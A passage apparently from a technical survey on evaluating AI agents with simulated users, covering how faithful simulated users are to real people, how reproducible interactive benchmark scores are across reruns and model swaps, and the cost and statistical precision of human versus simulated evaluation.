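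A simulated user that approves everything has few chances to contradict its profile, which probably explains the higher scores in VISTA. It also corrects the agent less and shows less frustration, and both count as good signs in the adapted SWE-Together measures. That makes sense for grading an agent, but a tester who used such a score to choose a simulated user might pick one that accepts a web page that doesn't load.

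The new suite has a similar problem. One part of it compares how groups of real and simulated users behave, including the kinds of message they send. If *p* is the share of messages of a given kind, the overlap is 100 × Σ min(*p*<sub>sim</sub>, *p*<sub>real</sub>). Suppose 40% of real users' messages request changes, 30% report faults and 30% give approval, while the shares for simulated users are 60%, 10% and 30%. The overlap is then 40 + 10 + 30 = 80.

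When simulated users stopped early, this overlap rose by 18 points on average. The undamaged users had talked longer than real people, so cutting them short made them look more realistic. This is much like the cheat that Schatzmann and colleagues described in 2005. The suite detected early stopping only through its checks on individual conversations.

Its combined score for group behaviour also tended to rise when a quarter or half of the users in a group approved broken work, and tended to fall only when all of them did. This may be because the undamaged users were more critical than real people, so adding some who approved everything brought the group's average closer to that of real people.

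### How far to trust the ten out of ten

Zhou and colleagues designed both the damage and the suite that detects all of it, and some of the measures closely match the damage. For example, they removed users' requirements and also built a measure of whether users keep their requirements. Much of the damage imitates failures that other researchers had reported, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. Still, the test would be more convincing if outsiders devised new kinds of damage after the suite was finished.

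The detection rule also favours suites with many measures, because each measure is another chance to detect something. The τ-bench study contributed only one index, and the researchers could test it only on groups.

Favouritism is the one kind of damage that only the new suite detected. It reduced agreement with the reference ranking by 0.04 on the new measure and by 0.03 on SimulatorArena's. The smaller drop counts as a miss because its confidence interval just reached zero. The new measure had a clearer advantage in filtering out damaged groups by score. With a cut-off that let through 5% of the groups with favouritism, it kept 98% of the undamaged groups, compared with 10% for the best earlier measure.

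Individual bad conversations were much harder to pick out. The researchers pooled five kinds of damage and set a cut-off that let through 5% of the damaged conversations. At that cut-off, the new suite's best measure kept only 10% of the undamaged ones, while a random filter would have kept 5%. A tester can therefore use the suite to compare simulated users on average, but can't rely on it to filter out individual bad conversations.

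People also did poorly at identifying the damaged conversation in a pair. They were right 56% of the time, counting each "unsure" as half right, and exactly half the time for users who stated every requirement at the start. Either some of the damage was slight or it is hard to recognise from reading.

### Six simulated users

Zhou and colleagues then used their suite to test six simulated users on 351 real sessions with 348 people in 23 languages. The suite scores ranking agreement, group behaviour, and fidelity to each person's goal, requirements and manner. The overall score is the geometric mean of these three scores, so a very low score on one lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

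| Simulated user | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Fidelity to the person | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, played by Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, played by Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, played by Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

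None of the six simulated users led on all three scores. The rank correlation between the first two columns is close to zero, so simulated users that behaved more like a realistic crowd weren't consistently better at ranking agents. Six is too few to rule out a relationship, but testers shouldn't assume that one of these scores can stand in for another.

The differences in the first column are also less certain than they look, because the suite tested only nine agents, which make 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's Kendall's τ of 0.67 means it ordered 30 pairs correctly, and Sonnet 5's 0.44 means it ordered 26 correctly.

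"Correctly" here means in agreement with real users' reactions as labelled by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which sorted users' messages into types such as acceptance, correction and rejection. An agent's score is its acceptances plus the times users stopped, minus corrections and rejections, all divided by the total number of reactions. For example, six acceptances, one stop and three corrections give a score of (6 + 1 − 3) / 10 = 0.4.

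Sonnet 4.6 labelled the simulated users' reactions as well. If it mistakes polite complaints for approval, it will overrate the same agents in both rankings, and the rankings will agree because of that shared error. A reference ranking based on users' own ratings would avoid this. Sonnet 4.6 may also be lenient towards Sonnet 5, which is from the same company and had the highest overall score as a simulated user.

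### What would the person have said?

Checks against a recording have the same problem as replay, because the recording doesn't show how the person would have answered a different agent. Hathidara and colleagues avoid this by making the agent follow the recorded conversation, so that the real and simulated users respond to nearly the same things. This compares the users' styles fairly, but it can't test how a simulated user reacts when a new agent departs from the recording.

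Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for moments when the real programmer objected. In one example, the agent committed all pending changes to the project's history without asking which ones to include, and the programmer corrected it. An agent that asked first would have given the programmer no reason for this complaint.

They therefore replayed 89 sessions with two versions of the same agent, one instructed to repeat the actions that the programmer had objected to and the other to avoid them. If the simulated programmer reacts properly, the agent that avoids them should meet more of the goals or need fewer messages from the user. The score is the percentage of goals met, multiplied by (*n*<sub>real</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>sim</sub> + 1), where *n*<sub>real</sub> and *n*<sub>sim</sub> are the numbers of messages the real and simulated users sent after the first. If both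 agents meet 80% of the goals and the real user sent five messages after the first, an agent that needs three scores 80 × 6/4 = 120, and one that needs seven scores 80 × 6/8 = 60.

With SWE-WhatIf as the user, the agent that avoided the actions had a win rate of 66.3%, counting ties as half a win. With three other simulated users, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

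A check against recorded replies alone would have missed most of the weakness in SWE-Together's simulated programmer. It has a script of the real user's later messages, and it reproduced recorded replies nearly as well as SWE-WhatIf, with an average similarity of 45.9 out of 100 compared with 49.1. But its win rate was only 55.6%. When the new agent departed from the recorded conversation, no scripted message fitted, so the simulated programmer mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue. In 96% of its conversations, it either let something pass where the real user had stepped in or kept going after the real user had stopped.

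Kim and colleagues compared each simulated user with chance rather than with the others, so SWE-WhatIf's 11-point lead over SWE-Together is less certain than the finding that it reacts at all. The test also covers only behaviour that someone objected to in the recording. If a new agent fills the code with comments and the real programmer never mentioned comments, SWE-WhatIf ignores them, although they might have annoyed the programmer.

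To check behaviour like this, a tester has to ask the person being simulated. Kim and colleagues had 16 users of coding agents read simulated versions of themselves working with three agents, for up to three turns each. The participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three participants said that their simulated self kept insisting on something they would have let go. A stronger test would be to have the same people continue their own sessions with the new agents, then compare their replies with the simulated ones.

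## Can interactive results be reproduced?

An agent's score may change from one week to the next even if the simulated user behaves realistically. Testers may want the same score when they rerun a test with nothing changed, when another laboratory repeats it from the published description, or when someone repeats it a year later. A test can offer one of these three kinds of reproducibility without the others. For example, a test whose simulated user runs on a commercial model is easy to rerun until the company withdraws the model.

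### Rerunning a test with a simulated user

GPT-4o passed 61.2% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average. In the single set of 115 conversations that Yao and colleagues checked by hand, one per task, it passed 65.2%. The tasks were the same, but language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the agent, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, and to 1 for the simulated customer.

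Setting the temperature to 0 for both the agent and the simulated user would not make the results identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents fixing software faults, with no user involved. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. They warn that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

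τ-bench's measure pass^*k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks, shows how consistent an agent is. If an agent has a 60% chance on every task, pass^4 is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. But suppose it always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 20% chance on the rest. Its average is still 60%, but pass^4 is about 50%, because the tasks it always passes survive any number of attempts. Unequal difficulty always raises pass^*k* above what equally difficult tasks with the same average would give.

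GPT-4o's pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight trials, was just under 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, the figure would be about 2%. So its success rate was well above 61% on some tasks and well below it on others.

The same measure can tell a tester how much a rerun is likely to move the score. A task with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), or *p* − *p*², from one attempt to the next. Averaged over all tasks, this is pass^1 minus pass^2. The standard deviation of the score from one run of *n* tasks is therefore

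√((pass^1 − pass^2) / *n*)

With 115 tasks, the overall success rate has a standard deviation across repeated runs of 4.6 points if the agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, but 2.6 points if it always succeeds on half the tasks and has a 20% chance on the rest. Two runs of each task are enough for a rough estimate of this standard deviation.

The simulated customer varies as well as the agent, so a low pass^*k* is not always due to the agent. Yao and colleagues read 40 failures and traced four to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, even though they had already run each retail task more than 40 times with another agent to look for such faults.

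### Changing the model that plays the user

Another laboratory may use a different model as the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested how much this matters by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and running all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulated customers:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
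| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error. But it is also the largest of six possible gaps, and three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so chance may explain some of it, though probably not all. The other three customers' results are close enough that they may not really differ.

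Seshadri and colleagues also suggest that scores may be more stable when the agent and the customer are similar models, because the standard deviation was lowest when GPT-4o played both. The evidence is weak, because even if two customers were equally variable, three runs of each would produce standard deviations at least as far apart as 1.2 and 3.3 nearly a quarter of the time.

Agents may score higher when Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer because it follows the customer's instructions better. It may also have seen the τ-bench tasks during training, since it was released after they were published. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They recommend reporting results with several user models, which would at least show how much scores depend on the choice of model.

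Chen and colleagues found smaller changes with TurnFlow's rule-guided user. They replaced the model behind it with each of two others in turn and ran four agents on the same 100 scenarios. One OpenAI agent's pass rate fell from 38% to 36% with one replacement and to 34% with the other. The other three agents' pass rates changed by at most 2 percentage points, and the ranking of the four agents stayed the same.

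The studies used different tasks and models, so the difference between 4 points and 9 may not be due to the rules. A fair test would make the same model swaps for a prompted user and a rule-guided one, on the same scenarios, and compare individual verdicts as well as pass rates.

Still, rules will probably help. In τ-bench, the model playing Yusuf Rossi determined when he mentioned his thermostat, and another model might have mentioned it at a different point. In TurnFlow, code determines this. A replacement model can misread the agent's reply or phrase a message differently, but it has much less influence over which facts the agent receives and when.

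### What tighter control gives up

TurnFlow's code responds to the effect of the agent's reply, regardless of its manner. If one agent rudely ignores the user's budget and another overlooks it while apologising for an earlier mistake, the code can choose the same correction for both. This makes the agents easier to compare, but a real customer might correct the polite agent and stop talking to the rude one.

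The messages can still sound natural. Three people rated 40 of the conversations 4.4 out of 5 on average for naturalness and flagged only 5.8% of turns as template-like. But the rules can only include an impatient customer, or one who raises requests one at a time, if the tester thinks of them. If the rules make every customer too helpful, each rerun will repeat that error, so a stable score can still be a poor estimate of success with real people.

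### Repeating the test a year later

Testers may be unable to repeat a study exactly after a company withdraws a model it used. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 in their experiments but could not because it was retired in October 2025. Testers can avoid this problem by using a model they can download and keep, though it may become a less convincing simulated user as newer models improve.

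Benchmarks change too. Chen and colleagues replaced some of TurnFlow's 490 scenarios for its public release, and in the new main comparison they also used a newer model for the simulated user and a different one to find evidence in the replies. Five agents appear in both comparisons. The original report averaged the five categories of scenario equally, and doing the same with the new results gives:

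| Agent | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic O-4.6 | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| GLM-5 | 40.3% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI 5.5 | 39.9% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.9% | 49.4% |

All five scores rose, by between 6 and 13 points. The OpenAI agent was almost level with GLM-5 on the original version and more than 5 points ahead on the revised one. Chen and colleagues warn against interpreting such differences as improvements in the agents. Someone who compared a new agent's score on the revised version with an old agent's score on the original could easily choose the worse agent.

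### Repeating a study with people

A repeat study usually needs new participants, and two people who do the same task with the same agent often have different experiences.

In SimulatorArena, Dou and colleagues found 186 pairs of participants who had written about the same topic with the same agent. In 78.5% of these pairs, the two participants rated their conversations differently, and in 41.9% the ratings differed by more than one point out of 10. Their ratings of the finished documents differed about as often. Some of this disagreement reflects personal taste, but the participants also had separate conversations, and one may have gone better than the other.

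Results also varied between users in tutoring, where the final answer was either right or wrong. In 35.3% of the 34 pairs who worked on the same problem with the same tutor, one person reached the right answer and the other didn't. An objective outcome check therefore doesn't remove the variation between users.

Even with averaging, a new group of participants could easily put agents as close as most of the writing agents in a different order.

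Other laboratories often lack the information they need to try to reproduce a result. In the ReproHum project, researchers repeat published studies in which people judged computer-written text. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project began with 177 papers. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, including any that would cost more than about $2,000 to repeat, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these gave enough public information to repeat the study, and half did not make clear how many people had taken part.

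The project team then wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers, and 39% replied. Many no longer had the files, often because they had been students who had since left. In the end, the team had every detail it needed for only 15 papers (13%). It chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five of them. The team gave up its plan to repeat the originals as they stood and decided to standardise and correct the studies first, then have two laboratories carry out each one.

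*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to an original. Two new laboratories reproduced the original ranking of all four systems. In another experiment, people rated from 0 to 100 how well six systems preserved a sentence's meaning. The system that came first in the original study, with a score of 90, came last in the repeat, with 46.

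Some repeat studies reproduced the ranking of systems but not their scores. In one case, people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The three systems averaged 4.95, 4.71 and 4.08 in the original study, and 4.38, 3.85 and 3.14 in the repeat. A developer choosing the best system would have picked the same one from either study, but a developer who required an average of at least 4 would have accepted all three systems based on the original and only one based on the repeat.

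Across experiments from three years, results varied less when more people gave judgements, when they had few answers to choose from, and when they compared texts instead of scoring each one. These features often occurred together, so the evidence can't show how much each one helps. The participants in these experiments read finished texts. When participants talk to the agent instead, the conversations also vary, so the results would probably be harder to reproduce.

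Unreliable human results also affect automatic tests. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of how researchers report human evaluations, notes that researchers increasingly use these evaluations to check language models that act as judges. If a second group of people would rank the agents differently, a judge or simulated user that disagrees with the first group may not be wrong.

### Static scores change as well

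Fixed messages remove one source of variation, but a static score also depends on the judge. The recorded booking conversations in MultiWOZ show how much this can matter. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, rescored 13 systems with a single script. These are the success rates for four of them:

| System | As first reported | With the shared script |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 81.8% | 70.3% |
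| SOLOIST | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| UniConv | 76.3% | 58.7% |
| MarCo | 77.8% | 87.2% |

This is partly because researchers had used different rules for success. Suppose a user wants a cheap Italian restaurant, and the system's database search finds three restaurants, two of which fit. One scoring script passed the system if any result fitted, and another only if all did. A third picked one result at random, so the system would have a two-thirds chance of passing. UBAR's original score was also too high because its script used some of the correct answers from the recordings.

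Using one evaluation script for every system in a study doesn't make its scores comparable with another study's. Cheng and colleagues also used a shared script, but they measured 82.8% for UBAR with replay, 12.5 points higher than Nekvinda and Dušek did. The scripts may not explain the whole gap, because Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the system themselves. But the gap is larger than the amount UBAR's score rose in their study when they switched from replay to a simulated user.

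Replacing an outdated script with a language model makes the results depend on one more specific model. In TurnFlow, using a different model to find evidence changed up to 8% of verdicts, so the pass rate could move by as much as 8 points even if the agent's replies stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested their filter, which removes scenarios with unstable verdicts. In a separate sample of 100 scenarios, 96 had stable verdicts for four agents and 93 for ten, where stable means that at most one of each agent's 15 verdicts differed from the rest. The filter therefore works fairly well for agents that weren't used to choose the scenarios. But it also removes cases that are hard to judge, which real customers may still bring.

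Correcting errors in a dataset can also make old and new scores incomparable. In 17.3% of turns, one revision of MultiWOZ changed the labels that record what the user wants. Some systems receive these labels as input, so they may score differently on the corrected data. Using the corrected version is usually right, but older systems then need to be retested on it.

Test material can also reach systems before the test. Nekvinda and Dušek found that 174 of MultiWOZ's 1,000 test conversations had the same user goal as a conversation in the data used to build systems. The test contained so few new facts that a system could in theory have memorised the database. The goals and correct endings of public interactive tests can leak too. Partly to avoid this, Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which came out a month before τ-bench. Keeping a test secret reduces the risk, but other laboratories then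 can't repeat it without the owner's help.

### What others need in order to repeat a test

A report should identify the exact version of the agent, its instructions, tools and settings, and the version of the tasks. For a simulated user, it should give the same details about the model, along with any rules and the conditions for ending a conversation. For human participants, it should state how many took part, how the tester recruited, trained and paid them, and exactly what they saw. ReproHum's laboratories record such details on a standard form.

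Reproducing a result also depends on the scoring method. Nekvinda and Dušek ask researchers to publish the exact scoring script and the systems' outputs. They had to leave some systems out of their own comparison because they couldn't obtain working code, models or outputs. If the complete conversations are published, another laboratory can score the old replies with a new judge and see how much of a difference in results comes from scoring alone.

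A single success rate doesn't show how much it would change on a rerun. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times independently, and choosing the number of runs based on the size of the improvement the tester wants to detect. Publishing the result of every run for each task lets readers calculate pass^*k* and check whether a few unstable tasks caused a change.

If the original user model or judge is no longer available, the tester can rerun the old agent alongside the new one, using the same replacements for both. Suppose the old agent scored 60% last year and scores 68% in the new set-up, while the new agent scores 70%. The new agent leads by 2 points, rather than the 10 points you would get by comparing its score with last year's result.

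## What does each method cost for the precision it gives?

A 2-point lead means little unless it is based on enough conversations, and the number a tester can afford depends on the price of each.

### Prices

Dou and colleagues paid crowdworkers $20 an hour, and their 909 conversations cost about $10,000, or $11 each. At that wage, $11 covers 33 minutes of work, including time to prepare and to rate the agent. Simulating the users cost less than 3% as much, or under 33 cents per conversation.

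Short conversations with people are much cheaper. *ChatBench* paid $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer for a session of nine conversations, each about one exam question, or roughly 55 to 70 cents per conversation. Specialists cost more. If a lawyer charged $100 an hour, a 33-minute session like those in SimulatorArena would cost $55.

These figures leave out the agent's own computing, which can be the largest expense in long tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) lists prices from a public leaderboard, with a median of $0.44 per task for serving τ-bench's airline customers and $3.26 for repairing software, where the most expensive agent cost $32 per task. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that use websites, reports that running recent models on 300 tasks cost from $166 to about $800, while judging the results cost less than $4. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao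 and colleagues (2026) had simulated users of different ages and backgrounds ask agents to do things in a web browser. The agent cost about $1.60 per run, and the simulated user and judges together cost about $0.06.

A simulated user therefore saves proportionally less when the agent is expensive. When the agent costs $3.26 per conversation, the total is about $14 with a crowdworker and $3.60 with a simulated user, so using a crowdworker is four times as expensive instead of 33 times. When the agent costs $32, using a crowdworker raises the total by only a third. Final-turn scoring also avoids most of the agent's cost, because the agent writes one reply instead of a whole conversation.

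Some costs are paid only once. Editing the conversations in MultiChallenge would have cost about $6,700 at $20 an hour, but every later agent can be tested on them. Language models can write tasks for simulated users more cheaply. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) spent $725 on a harder set of tasks for τ²-bench, with most tasks costing about $2.50 each. It spent another $520 on running six agents with two simulated users.

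### Telling two agents apart

Suppose agent A succeeds with 60% of users and agent B with 65%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent conversations needed for each agent is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)²

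The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Each term in square brackets is the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome. This makes *n* 7.85 × 0.4675 / 0.0025, or about 1,470 conversations per agent. Testing both agents would cost about $32,000 with people at $11 per conversation and under $1,000 with simulated users.

Halving the gap between two agents roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it, so small differences are very expensive to detect. Distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350 conversations per agent and $7,800 with people, while distinguishing 60% from 62% takes about 9,300 per agent and $205,000.

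Real studies usually need more conversations than this because the same person often holds several. In SimulatorArena, each person held about 8.5 conversations on average. If scores from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the 909 conversations would estimate an average score about as precisely as 520 conversations with different people.

### Testing both agents on the same tasks

Giving both agents the same tasks removes the noise that comes from one agent getting easier tasks than the other. If their scores on a task have correlation *r* and about the same variance σ², the variance of the difference per task falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − *r*), and the number of conversations needed falls in proportion. With *r* = 0.5, the tester needs about 735 conversations per agent instead of 1,470, and the study with people costs $16,000.

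*r* depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If both agents have a 60% chance of success on every task, *r* is 0 and sharing tasks saves no conversations. If both instead always succeed on half the tasks and have a 20% chance on the rest, they still average 60%, but the variance in success rate between tasks is 0.16, out of a total variance of 0.24. *r* is then 0.67, and sharing tasks saves two-thirds of the conversations.

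Static tests gain the most from this because fewer other things vary. When TurnFlow's models answered the same user messages a second time, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. A simulated user may raise the customer's requests in a different order on each run, which adds noise that the two agents don't share. In tests with people, the two agents usually also get different customers. One person could do the task with both agents, but would remember the first attempt.

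*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit for translation systems, which people rate on fixed texts. Giving the systems different texts rather than the same ones raised the variance of a comparison by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. Those increases correspond to an *r* of about 0.14 to 0.64, so a tester can't safely assume 0.5 without checking.

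A tester can also drop tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails, since they cost as much to run as the others but give little information about which agent is better. Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings from the reduced sets stayed close to those from the full benchmark. Predictions of the agents' full scores were much less accurate when the new agents differed from those used to choose the tasks. The method therefore suits a shop choosing between agents better than one that needs an agent's full score to decide how many staff to keep.

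### Bias against noise

Running more simulated conversations reduces noise, but it doesn't correct for differences between simulated users and people. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and 14 points higher with some simulated users. Even a million conversations with those simulated users would leave the estimate 14 points too high.

The squared error to expect from an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. For *n* independent conversations with people, who by definition have no bias here, this is 0.636 × 0.364 / *n*. For unlimited simulated ones, it is the bias squared. Setting the two equal gives the number of human conversations that would do as well:

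| Overstatement by simulated users | Human conversations with the same expected error | Cost at $11 each |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 12 | $130 |
| 5 points | 93 | $1,000 |
| 2 points | 580 | $6,400 |

A study of twelve human conversations is very inaccurate, with a typical error of 14 points. An unlimited number of simulated conversations with a bias of that size would be just as inaccurate, even though the error bars would be tiny.

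When two agents are ranked, any bias they share cancels, so only the difference between their biases matters. By the same calculation as before, if the biases differ by 4 points, unlimited simulation estimates B's lead over A about as well as 290 human conversations per agent, which would cost $6,400. If they differ by 2 points, it does about as well as 1,170 human conversations per agent, which would cost nearly $26,000.

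The difference in bias between agents is hard to measure because the tester needs human results for several of them.

### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

A tester can also use both kinds of conversation in one estimate. Simulated users attempt a large set of tasks, people attempt a random sample of the same tasks with the same agent, and the tester calculates

estimate = *Y* + λ(*F*<sub>all</sub> − *F*<sub>matched</sub>)

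*Y* is the success rate with people. *F*<sub>all</sub> is the simulated success rate on all the tasks, and *F*<sub>matched</sub> is the simulated rate on the tasks that people also did. Suppose people succeed on 62% of 200 tasks, while simulated users succeed on 78% of the same 200 and 75% of all 5,000, so the 200 were apparently a little easier than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 62 + 0.5 × (75 − 78) = 60.5%. The simulated users' higher success rate doesn't bias the estimate because the excess is present in both simulated rates and cancels.

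When simulation is plentiful, *F*<sub>all</sub> has almost no noise, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ<sub>Y</sub>² + λ²σ<sub>F</sub>² − 2λρσ<sub>Y</sub>σ<sub>F</sub>) / *n*

where *n* is the number of human conversations, σ<sub>Y</sub> and σ<sub>F</sub> are the standard deviations of human and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them on the same task. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>F</sub>, which leaves σ<sub>Y</sub>²(1 − ρ²) / *n*. People alone would give σ<sub>Y</sub>² / *n*. The tester therefore gets the same precision with a fraction ρ² fewer human conversations.

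In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) introduced this kind of estimate for rating machine-written text and proved that no unbiased method can do better in the worst case with the same information. Statisticians now usually call it *prediction-powered inference*. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning such studies, including ones that compare two groups.

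In ChatBench, ρ was about 0.45 between a model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it, and 0.63 between the trained simulated user's accuracy with GPT-4o and people's. The inexpensive score in the formula can therefore come from a static test as well as from a simulated user. The static test would reduce the human sample by 0.45² = 20%, and the simulated user would reduce it by 0.63² = 40%. To compare a 60% agent with a 65% agent, the sample would fall from about 1,470 per agent to 1,170 with the static test or 885 with the simulated user.

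If both agents do the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the *difference* in their scores with human users and the difference with simulated users. Scores from simulated users might predict which tasks are hard but not which agent does better on each, in which case simulation would save little.

### What the saving is worth in money

The savings of 20% and 40% assume that simulated conversations are free and unlimited. If simulated users attempt *M* tasks and people attempt *n* of them, the saving is only ρ²(1 − *n*/*M*), which is zero when people attempt all *M*. For example, a tester who has people attempt all 165 τ-bench tasks would gain nothing from this correction by simulating the same 165.

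More simulated tasks therefore save human conversations but also cost money. If *c* is the price of a simulated conversation as a share of the price of a human one, the cheapest mixture costs

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*c*)²

times as much as an equally precise study with people alone. These are the totals for comparing the two agents at $11 and 33 cents per conversation:

| Method | Human conversations per agent | Simulated conversations per agent | Cost for both agents |
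|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,470 | 0 | $32,000 |
| People only, same tasks, *r* = 0.5 | 735 | 0 | $16,000 |
| Combined, ρ = 0.45 | 1,270 | 3,700 | $30,000 |
| Combined, ρ = 0.63 | 1,010 | 4,700 | $25,000 |
| Simulated users only | 0 | 1,470 | $1,000 |

The combined method cuts the cost by 6% with the weaker correlation and 22% with the stronger one. If each simulated conversation cost 5 cents, roughly TurnFlow's price, the savings would be 15% and 33%. The savings also grow when people cost more. With specialists at $55 and simulated users at 33 cents, the method would save 32%, or about $51,000, at a correlation of 0.63.

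An expensive agent reduces the saving from the combined method, because the agent has to run in the simulated conversations too. If it costs $3.26 per conversation, the combined method with ρ = 0.63 costs about a fifth more than using people alone. ChatBench's correlation came from averaging ten simulated conversations per question. If a tester needs ten per task to reach 0.63, the saving falls from 33% to 17% when each simulated conversation costs 5 cents, and disappears when each costs 33 cents.

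The method in the last row of the table is far cheaper than the others, but unlike them, it measures which agent does better with simulated users.

### Why real savings are often small

ChatBench calculated its correlations from accuracies averaged over at least five answers per question. A single conversation is noisier because one person may misread a question that four others understood, and no simulated user can predict that misreading from the question alone.

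Chaganty and colleagues include this noise in their formula. They define γ as the variation between people judging the same item, divided by the variation between items. The saving is then ρ² / (1 + γ), where ρ is now the correlation with the average judgment of a very large number of people. In their data, γ was between 0.36 and 1.23. If γ were 1 in ChatBench and each accuracy were an average over five people, the savings of 20% and 40% would fall to about 12% and 24%.

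The measured savings were 7% to 13% for ratings of summaries and answers to questions. A perfect automatic score would have cut the number of ratings by more than half. Having people correct a summary instead of rating it reduced γ from 1.00 to 0.36, but raised the price per summary from about $0.15 to $0.40.

Automatic scores have improved since 2018, but in five of the translation datasets used by Gao and colleagues, the best score for each saved only 9% to 19% of human ratings. One scoring program's average scores for whole translation systems had a correlation of 0.98 with people's, yet it saved only 6%. Its scores showed which systems were good overall, but not how two systems would compare on a particular sentence. A simulated user that ranks systems much as people do may also save few human ratings.

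### Choosing which tasks people do

A tester can use simulated scores to choose which tasks people attempt, instead of using them to correct the estimate. Simulated users attempt every task, the tester groups the tasks by simulated success rate, and people then attempt a random sample of tasks from each group in proportion to its size. This prevents the human sample from containing too many easy tasks by chance.

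Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried this on existing human ratings of language models' answers. On their preference datasets, sampling from ten groups reduced the squared error by 7% to 38%, and a correction without grouping reduced it by 5% to 38%. Once the tasks were grouped, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1% to 5%, because both methods use the same information.

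Grouping also seems to carry little risk. When the researchers shuffled the automatic scores to make them uninformative, the error was about the same as without groups. Giving more human ratings to the groups where the automatic scores seemed least certain was riskier. For one system, it raised the squared error by 72%, because the automatic scores indicated high certainty but were wrong for answers on which the human verdicts varied. More precise scores for individual systems didn't always improve the choice of the best system.

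### Measuring the correlation first

One objection to these methods is that a tester needs to know ρ to plan the study but can only estimate it with data from people. If the first 100 matched tasks give a correlation of 0.63, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.74. The saving could then be anywhere from 24% to 54%, and the tester would already have spent $1,100 on people.

The objection is serious for planning the study but matters less for its result. The first 100 conversations can count towards the final sample, and a wrong guess about ρ makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the simulated users are uninformative, the tester can set λ to 0 and still have an ordinary human study, though it may be too small.

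Taking ρ from an earlier agent is riskier. If the old agent asked for the customer's order number and the new one doesn't, simulated and real customers may find different tasks difficult, and the correlation could fall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on replacing participants with language models, warns that such corrections depend on conditions researchers must justify and may bring only modest gains. One condition is that the tester randomly chooses which tasks people do. If people do only the short tasks to save money, the corrected estimate may still be wrong for the long ones.

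Very small human samples can also make the standard test for a combined estimate unreliable. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 human-rated items, the test gave false positives up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the score differences at random to see how large a gap chance can produce, kept the rate close to 5%.
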